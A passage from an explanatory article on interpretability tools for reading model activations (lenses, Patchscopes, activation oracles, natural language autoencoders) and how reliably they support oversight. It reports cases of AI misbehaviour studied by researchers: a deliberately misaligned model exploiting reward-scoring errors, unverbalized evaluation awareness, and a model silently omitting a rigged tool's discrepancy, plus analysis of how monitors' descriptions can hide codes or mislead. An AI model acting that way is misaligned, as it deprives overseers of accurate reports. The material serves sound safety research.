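Researchers should be able to tell some of these explanations apart because they predict different things. If the cause is noise, the readout should change when researchers recompute the lens from another sample of prompts. If the concept has no name, the readout should be stable, and removing the underlying direction should change the model's behaviour consistently. If the content is real but unrecognised, someone with the right knowledge may identify it. For example, the lens gave a protein's function from its raw sequence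 of letters, and a reader who knew no biology could easily have dismissed that readout as noise.

Nanda found a possible case of this while replicating the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The readouts for ambiguous sentences contained Chinese characters for phrases such as "what does this mean", and the characters seemed to affect how the model processed those sentences. This preliminary evidence suggests that a token with no obvious connection to a text's subject may describe what the model is doing with the text.

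A nameless concept could also produce a readout that looks sensible, which is probably more dangerous. The lens ranks every token, so some word always comes first. As with automatic labels, a close match such as "angry" for the refund model's feature would hide how the concept differs from the word. A concept that matches no word well would instead spread its score over many tokens. The sharpness of the peak is therefore worth reporting along with the words, although a sharp peak doesn't prove that the word is right.

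The tests used to compare lenses count how often a lens recovers a known intermediate concept, and the researchers chose only concepts with single-token names. A lens could therefore get a perfect score and still miss every concept that has no name.

A list of words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the words are related, or whether the model is asserting anything about them. The words don't each correspond to a separate concept, either. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also gave "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the 25 active lens vectors may be facets of a single state of mind. Butlin and colleagues point out that the count could also be too low, since it leaves out anything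 without a token.

### Concepts longer than one token

Many ordinary concepts take several tokens, and the lens breaks them up. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to recombine. Gurnee and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which is the template lens. It starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, a model writes short passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers average the target model's activations at the point where the word would come next. Swapping the resulting vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, while swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens did not. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its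 vocabulary beforehand.

The oracle lens replaces the fixed vocabulary with another model trained to propose phrases whose vectors add up to the activation. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!" This method is close to describing activations in sentences, but it requires training two extra models.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose the Concept Lens, a method that needs less computation. It treats the words from an ordinary lens as possible beginnings of longer phrases. In one example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and "black" is eighth on the ordinary lens's list. The target model receives the prompt and the word "black", and completes it in several ways, such as "black hole". The researchers then run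 the model on a fixed text for each candidate phrase, with an instruction to remember the phrase followed by the unrelated sentence that the capital of France is Paris. They average the activations over that sentence and subtract their usual values to get a vector for the phrase. Finally, the method ranks the phrases and single tokens together by how well they match the original activation, and "black hole" ranks first.

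Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 prompts with a multi-token intermediate concept, using five open models. The expected concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens, and in 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. The figure for the template lens was 21.7%, largely because its list included only about a quarter of the concepts. Generating the right phrase is evidently harder than ranking it highly, since the Concept Lens placed it in the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and lens, when the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

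Longer phrases can reveal distinctions that single words probably would not. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a self-contradictory one, but the top-ranked phrase for the second was "contradiction between the statements".

Swaps provide some evidence that the phrases correspond to something the model uses. Replacing one phrase's vector with another's brought the answer matching the new phrase into the top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with at most 5% for random directions. Gong and colleagues caution that a model may not actually represent the intermediate concept that a prompt seems to require, so some of the cases where the method doesn't find that concept could be correct. The method's candidates are all short phrases. It can find a concept that takes three words to express, but if no short phrase fits, it will still rank the closest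 one first.

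## Translating internal states into sentences

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in sentences. It can write that the model being studied takes the user for a Russian speaker, whereas a lens would only list "Russian". It can also use fifty words to describe a concept that has no name. But it can confabulate, writing fluent claims about the activation that aren't true.

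### Patching an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizer needs no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on one text and saves an activation. It then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replaces the activation at "X" with the saved one. The model continues as if the prompt contained whatever the saved activation represents. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", activations from early layers produced text about Great Britain, those from later layers produced text about the Great Depression, and those from still later layers produced text about Alexander. The model apparently needs several layers to identify which "Great" the text refers to. *SelfIE* (2024) similarly has a model explain its own activations in ordinary language.

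Moving the activation to a new prompt prevents the output from drawing on anything else in the original text. But the remaining layers can add facts the model learned in training. If the output mentions Aristotle, Alexander's tutor, that fact may have been in the activation, or the later layers may have supplied it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later computation.

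This kind of patching is also often brittle. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) explains that the model normally receives word embeddings at its input and has never learned to read middle-layer activations there. The paper's solution is to train the model that reads the activations.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Pan and colleagues start from a prompt such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" Another model writes questions and answers about the instruction, for example that the assistant will speak like a pirate. A copy of the target model then learns from a dataset of 16,732 examples to give those answers based on the target's activations. In much of the training data, the copy receives only the activations that come after the instruction, so it has to use the trace the instruction left in them and can't read off the word "pirate".

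Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it receives. They then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way. It often guesses wrong, and it answers even when its confidence is low because it was not trained to express doubt.

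Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared these methods on one test. They took activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the end of short texts, asked about each text's gist and details, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Patchscopes averaged 0.03, SelfIE 0.12, Activation Oracles 0.42 and LatentQA 0.48. Their own method scored 0.61. It rebuilds the source text from the activation, then has a separate model answer from the rebuilt text alone, so a person can inspect that text. But the test measures how well a method recovers the input text, which may differ from the model's interpretation of it.

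These question-answering models are trained only on answers that somebody already has, whether from an instruction the researchers supplied, from human labels, or from the text itself. The secret-word result shows that an oracle can answer questions beyond those in its training, but no training example can teach it to report a distinction that nobody has drawn. The user also has to know what to look for, as with a probe, and an overseer of the refund model would have no reason to ask about late birthday presents.

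### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) tests a description of an activation by rebuilding the activation from it, so it doesn't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor, predicts h from z alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), one of several outside tests of the method, likens it to a sparse autoencoder that uses ordinary English instead of a learned dictionary.

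Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output and every activation has been scaled to length 1. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructions give 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

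The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. It takes a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and it generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map with a constant term converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

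The loss doesn't require z to be readable or true, so two large networks could learn to use a code of meaningless tokens. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at random points and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably be using to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

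Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each, and descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn more reward. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions as they come in. The verbalizer also pays a penalty,

β · D_KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the supervised stage),

where D_KL measures how far its word probabilities have moved from where they started and β sets the weight of the penalty. This keeps the text fluent. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6–0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

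Although the method is largely unsupervised, its supervised stage gives the verbalizer a human vocabulary. Claude wrote the descriptions for that stage without seeing the activations, guessing from the text what a model might be attending to. The penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from that style of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

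### Editing a description to change behaviour

Researchers can also test an NLA's descriptions by editing them, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description back into an activation. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

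With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the smaller Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. Choosing the wrong layer may therefore have caused some of the failures.

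This is fairly weak evidence that the description captured a plan, because adding anything that encodes "mouse" could make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit named no number, so it probably worked by changing how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and it doesn't seem to appear at all through Anthropic's public interface.

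### Finding hypotheses nobody had thought of

NLAs may be most useful when researchers don't know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

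This suggested that the model had learned to look for a user's "real" native language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These faulty examples are good independent evidence for the descriptions. It is hard to think of a question for an oracle that would have led the researchers to them. An oracle asked directly whether the user was Russian might also have guessed "yes" from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answerers, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about ten percentage points in either direction.

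They also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model didn't put into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of it on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model toward believing it was in a test, and mostly fell when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. The percentages aren't meaningful as absolute rates, because a transcript counted as aware if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens suggested awareness.

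In a harder test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5, which was trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scores a model's answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with under 3% with other tools.

### Looking for hidden codes

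The verbalizer could pass information to the reconstructor through word choice or punctuation, which a person reading the description would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. It fell much more when they compressed a description to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

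These tests rule out codes that depend on exact wording, but not codes that depend on meaning. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a complaint about a late birthday present" whenever the refund model's unnamed feature is active, whether or not the message mentions a present. A French translation would preserve the phrase's meaning, so the reconstructor could still recover the feature. A reader would mistake the phrase for a false statement about the message.

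### Which claims tend to be false

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, its NLA description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from such descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about themes were right most often, followed by claims about named people, then quotations and other details. Most false claims were at least related to the subject.

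The training objective probably explains this pattern. If a passage concerns a Korean dynasty, mentioning the dynasty moves the reconstruction most of the way toward the right activation. Naming the wrong king adds little error, because the activations for two kings of the same dynasty are likely to be similar. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, the error rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false but related claims than for unrelated ones. These were noisy averages, so reconstruction error is a poor test of any single claim.

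Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. A theme usually persists from one token to the next, while the verbalizer may make up new details each time. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods. However, these patterns come from claims about the input text, and it is unclear whether they hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

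*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. A judge found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in their descriptions. For example, one source text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was revealing a stage performer's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative, since a judge could use the description alone to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

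The two groups disagree about how training affects truthfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while writing quality steadily declined. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved, possibly because they used different models and a different judge. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

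### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each with length 1. The reconstructor's best single guess, say "right", has an average squared error of 2. A true description such as "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the best guess is still wrong half the time, with a squared error of 4. The average therefore remains 2, so the description earns no reward even though it is informative.

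Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies midway between right and up, the description "horizontal" identifies right as the correct direction and earns a reward. The table compares Flow-NLA with the original method, with usefulness measured by accuracy on questions about the source text.

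| Target model | Method | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original, retrained | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Original, retrained | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Original, retrained | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

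Flow-NLA reduces confabulation with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of its claims are still unsupported. The new reward also favours any claim that helps predict the activation, even if the claim is false.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) worked with Qwen3 8B and gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 rounds in which a judge directly rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and among their other tests, results clearly worsened only on the one for concepts injected by steering. When they applied the judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For example, it described a notice from a Korean language programme only as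 an "academic event or presentation announcement".

More training didn't always help either. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at reconstruction and at revealing secret words, but got worse at describing how the model had solved a mathematics problem internally and at revealing when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that facts more useful for reconstruction displace facts useful to an auditor. If so, the FVE is a poor guide to when to stop training.

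The researchers also found evidence that the descriptions contain information the model can't readily report. Qwen3 8B predicted an author's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried. All three properties have ordinary names, though, and the researchers chose them in advance.

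### What English does to a concept it lacks

An NLA could paraphrase an unnamed concept, use the nearest familiar phrase, or leave the concept out. Some evidence suggests that verbalizers are flexible enough to paraphrase. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations by arithmetic, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the results to NLAs trained only on single activations. When they used activations taken at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, in this case "queen". Verbalizers can therefore describe some combinations that were absent from their training. But every expected answer was an existing word or name, so the experiment doesn't show how verbalizers describe concepts that have no name.

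A full paraphrase often adds little reward over a familiar phrase. Suppose the refund model's feature accounts for 5% of the variance in an activation, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for "angry customer". Leaving the feature out lowers FVE by 5 points. Writing "angry customer" recovers 0.8² = 64% of that, or 3.2 points, in two words. Adding that the feature also responds to polite notes about late presents, but not to sarcasm, could recover at most another 1.8 points. The reconstructor would have to infer the right direction from that unusual definition, and the penalty would discourage wording unlike the summaries the verbalizer started from. The verbalizer therefore seems most likely to use the familiar phrase, at least for concepts that partly overlap with a familiar one.

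The advice to trust themes over details makes this worse. The theme "angry customer" would recur across tokens, while the late presents would look like a detail the verbalizer made up. A careful reader would therefore keep the familiar part of the description and discard the part that shows how the model's concept differs from the familiar one.

NLAs sometimes omit concepts that English can express. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions of the neighbouring tokens didn't mention this suspicion. In the auditing game, descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned errors in the scoring system, while those from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits, such as the one about chocolate. A concept may therefore be missing because of the choice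 of token or layer, rather than because English lacks words for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", as when a model can't report the trigger of a hidden behaviour that other methods can detect. They are uncertain whether an NLA would find safety-relevant information of this kind.

### What the unexplained variance shows

An FVE of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be thinking that English can't express, but the remainder also includes ordinary details that the verbalizer omitted or got wrong, mistakes by the reconstructor, and variation that may have no effect on the model's behaviour. A concept that matters in one conversation in ten thousand would barely change the average FVE, whether or not the NLA could describe it. Variance is also a poor measure of importance. In the Jacobian lens experiments,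 the small word-like part of a concept had an outsized effect.

The explained part of the variance is no safer to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA could therefore score well by quoting the text without describing anything the model had inferred from it. One of their variants, which received 12 neighbouring activations at once, quoted more of the text, with its longest verbatim quotation averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

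Studying the remainder itself, h − R(z), would be more informative than measuring its average size. If the same direction appears in the remainders of many activations, and removing that direction consistently changes the model's behaviour, the NLA is missing something the model uses. A researcher could then look at the texts where the direction is strongest, write a description by hand and give it to the reconstructor. If the direction reappears in the reconstruction, English was adequate and the verbalizer hadn't learned to describe the concept. If it doesn't, the description may be wrong, the reconstructor may be unable to use it, or the concept may be hard to convey in English.

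## Testing whether a readable translation is true

A false description of an activation can be just as fluent as a true one. Comparing the description with the input text exposes some errors in claims about the text. But overseers mostly want to know what the model believes or plans, and the text is rarely enough to determine that. Researchers have therefore designed tests that a false description should fail. Current verbalizers do poorly on most of these tests, although their descriptions have still led researchers to findings that held up.

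### Information that the input does not give away

Suppose a customer writes "This is the third time I've asked!" and a verbalizer describes the refund model's activation as "an angry customer". Anyone who read the message could have written that. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers provide more information than that. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A description with no privileged information may still be true, but it could have come from the input text or from what the verbalizer learned in training.

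Their first experiment used questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. The verbalizer answered from the target model's activations. The baseline, an ordinary copy of the model, was given the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline averaged 0.64 across six sets of questions, the same as the LatentQA method and well above Patchscopes at 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored higher than both. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model.

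They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstructed text alone. When the reconstruction used every token's activations, the average score was again about 0.64. Activations evidently preserve enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer by, in effect, rereading it. This doesn't prove that verbalizers work that way, since different methods can reach the same score.

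The third experiment separated the routes by giving the target model facts that the verbalizer didn't have. Li and colleagues created biographies of fictional people, with details such as country of origin and favourite food, and trained only the target on them. In one version, the details fitted the names, so a Japanese-sounding name might go with Japan. In a second, they shuffled the details among the names. In a third, they invented both the names and the details. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin on Llama.

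| Version | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Details shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Names and details invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The other two rows make the 0.72 less impressive. On the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. On the invented version, both methods scored zero for all six details, although a separate check confirmed that the target had learned them. The invented version is the closest of the three to an unfamiliar concept, because the target had knowledge that the verbalizer lacked.

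The zeros may have arisen partly because the activations contained little of this information. A model could store someone's favourite food and retrieve it only when a question requires it. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe recovered the details from the activations only 18–38% of the time.

In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the invented people. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but LatentQA scored 12–45%, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24–50%. Lucky guesses probably explain some of this, especially for Patchscopes, which gets credit if any one of its many outputs contains the answer. The higher LatentQA scores suggest that the verbalizer's answers came from its own training, even though they were presented as the target's knowledge.

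The activation oracles described earlier provide some evidence on the other side, since they sometimes named a secret word that never appeared in the conversation. However, the model had been hinting at the word, so a reader of the text might sometimes have guessed it too.

### Why a good reconstruction proves so little

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader of an NLA's description will learn anything true. This holds even though the description has to let a reconstructor rebuild the activation, which seems to tie it more closely to the target.

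To see why, suppose the refund model's activations each consist of two numbers, and two NLAs describe them. The second NLA is a copy of the first, except that its verbalizer swaps "angry" and "polite" in everything it writes, and its reconstructor swaps them back before computing the activations.

| Activation | First NLA's description | Second NLA's description | Reconstruction by either |
|---|---|---|---|
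| Angry message, (1, 0) | "an angry customer" | "a polite customer" | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Polite message, (0, 1) | "a polite customer" | "an angry customer" | (0.1, 0.9) |

Each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whichever NLA produced it. But someone who reads the descriptions as ordinary English will be right about both messages with the first NLA and wrong about both with the second.

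The general proof is just as short. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ any relabelling that turns each possible text into a different one without merging any two. The relabelled verbalizer writes σ(V(h)), and the relabelled reconstructor undoes σ before it reads. The reconstruction is then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

which is what it was before. Every score that depends only on the reconstruction is therefore unchanged, while the descriptions can now mean anything to a human reader.

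A wholesale swap like this is unlikely in practice, because NLA training starts from ordinary English summaries and penalises the verbalizer for drifting from them. Any confidence we have in what the words mean comes from those two features of training, and a higher FVE alone does not increase it. Denamganaï also notes that reconstruction and truth might still be correlated among the NLAs that training produces.

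Some evidence suggests that an NLA can achieve good reconstruction even when few of its claims are plausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, one in the usual way and one whose supervised stage used deliberately implausible descriptions. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and 0.7% of the second's. The judge may have been too strict, and even the implausible descriptions tended to get the last word of the text right, which may account for much of the reconstruction. But if a correct last word is enough, reconstruction barely tests the other claims. In another audit that Denamganaï cites, a researcher reversed one claim at a time in an NLA's descriptions, and the reconstruction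 got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the important claims.

### Choosing the true account from a line-up

Denamganaï proposes testing descriptions by whether they help a reader reject false accounts. He ran about a hundred real chatbot conversations through Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and obtained an NLA description of one activation near the end of each. An ordinary copy of Qwen2.5 7B read each conversation and wrote a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then edited that account into up to eight false versions, each with one or two false claims. One version changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. Denamganaï kept a false version only if its new words did not appear in the conversation and a judge who had read the conversation consistently preferred the true account.

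A reader then receives some evidence, such as the NLA's description, and compares the candidates. The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. But an edited sentence can sound slightly off, and a reader may do better than 0.5 without any useful evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated every test with evidence from a different conversation. The result is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the gain measures how far the right evidence takes the reader from that floor to a perfect score:

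gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

For example, a language model that read Qwen's NLA descriptions scored 0.615, with a floor of 0.563. It gained 0.052 of the 0.437 possible above the floor, or about 12%. This figure may be slightly too high, because a description of the wrong conversation can mislead a reader and lower the floor.

In an easier set of line-ups, the false candidates accurately described other conversations, so the reader only had to identify which conversation the activation came from. The table shows the gains for Qwen.

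| Reader and evidence | Identifying the conversation | Rejecting close rivals | Rejecting close rivals, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, NLA description | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA's own reconstructor, NLA description | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe, activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The reconstructor's row compares the activation the reconstructor builds from each candidate with the one it builds from the description. The reconstructor's gain nearly disappeared when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account, so the gain had come mostly from wording. The language model kept its small gain. On Gemma's descriptions it did about twice as well, scoring roughly 25% with either wording, but this is still far below what was possible with the transcript.

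The descriptions therefore help identify which conversation an activation came from, but they are of very little use for deciding which of two similar claims is true. This is expected, because training never requires a description to rule anything out. A description of the refund model might easily distinguish one message from a hundred others without helping us decide whether the model is responding to the customer's anger or to the late present.

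Two controls make the result more credible. When Denamganaï added the made-up word "zorblax" to both the description and the true account, the language model chose correctly almost every time, so it was using its evidence. The second control showed that a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the failure. Given Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor rejected rivals as well as Qwen's own did, although it had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer. Gemma's descriptions showed signs of a private code only before the rewording, when Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more from them than Qwen's did.

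The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair. The judge that filtered the rivals had read the same transcript, so it left few rivals that a transcript reader would find difficult. The details missing from the descriptions may also be absent from the activation, since the linear probe did poorly too. The line-ups are a good measure of what an overseer can learn from one description, but they don't establish that the verbalizer loses the information.

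### Whether a hint caused the answer

Denamganaï's second test is more relevant to oversight, because it concerns a fact about the model's processing that the transcript doesn't reveal. Qwen2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. If it answers B on its own but D when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D, the hint caused the answer. In the matching control, the professor favours B and the model answers B, as it would have without the hint. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted answer, and only a run without the hint can distinguish them. The reader has to choose between an account in which the hint caused the answer and one in which it made no difference.

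A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish the two cases, with an AUROC of 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another. None of the 465 NLA descriptions at that position mentioned the hint. No reader gained more than 8% from the descriptions, even in the versions of the test designed to exclude shortcuts.

The probe might have relied on one such shortcut, detecting that the hinted option was wrong. A hint that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while a control hint often pointed to the right one. On questions the model got wrong by itself, where this clue is useless, the probe still reached 0.84, though from only 14 questions. Denamganaï had also chosen the position, out of nine, where the probe did best. But the probe did better still at the same position in Gemma, at 0.87 and 0.76, so a lucky choice of position probably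 doesn't explain the result. None of Gemma's 630 descriptions mentioned the hint either.

The comparison still gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on labelled examples of exactly this distinction. The NLA's descriptions had to mention the distinction without a prompt, when they could have covered anything else in the activation. At the end of the hint, Qwen's descriptions did reflect its content, whether or not the hint went on to change the answer. Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle on Gemma, but only with the prompt "Describe this text", and it did no better. An oracle prompted directly about the hint might have done well. The experiment does show that if a description doesn't mention something, an overseer can't take that as evidence that the activation didn't contain it.

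### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that these failures follow from the criterion itself. A reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, just as a librarian can fetch a book by its shelf number without learning what the book is about.

By the paper's standard, an explanation must survive an intervention that could have proved it wrong. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had meant something else, the swap should not have produced that answer. NLA training does not expose a false description in this way, as long as the reconstructor can use it.

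Researchers can use interventions to test NLA descriptions, as in the experiment where they edited "reward" to "penalty" and the model chose odd numbers more often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the edited state affects the choice, but not that the original description revealed a belief. The edit adds information, so the model may be responding much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. This objection seems right, because steering shows what a concept does once it is present, and the edit might have worked even if the original description had been wrong. An overseer mainly needs to know whether the model was taking the reward into account before anyone intervened, which matters more than whether the state deserves to be called a belief.

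### Using descriptions as leads

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as leads. Leads can be valuable even if most are wrong, as long as checking them doesn't take too much work, so the case for NLAs doesn't depend on individual claims being true.

In one audit, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then reused that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Only the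 descriptions support these two conclusions, and the second relies on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, which is weak evidence given the results of the hint experiment.

### Changing what the model should believe

Evaluation awareness is harder to check because nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief and looked at whether the descriptions changed to match.

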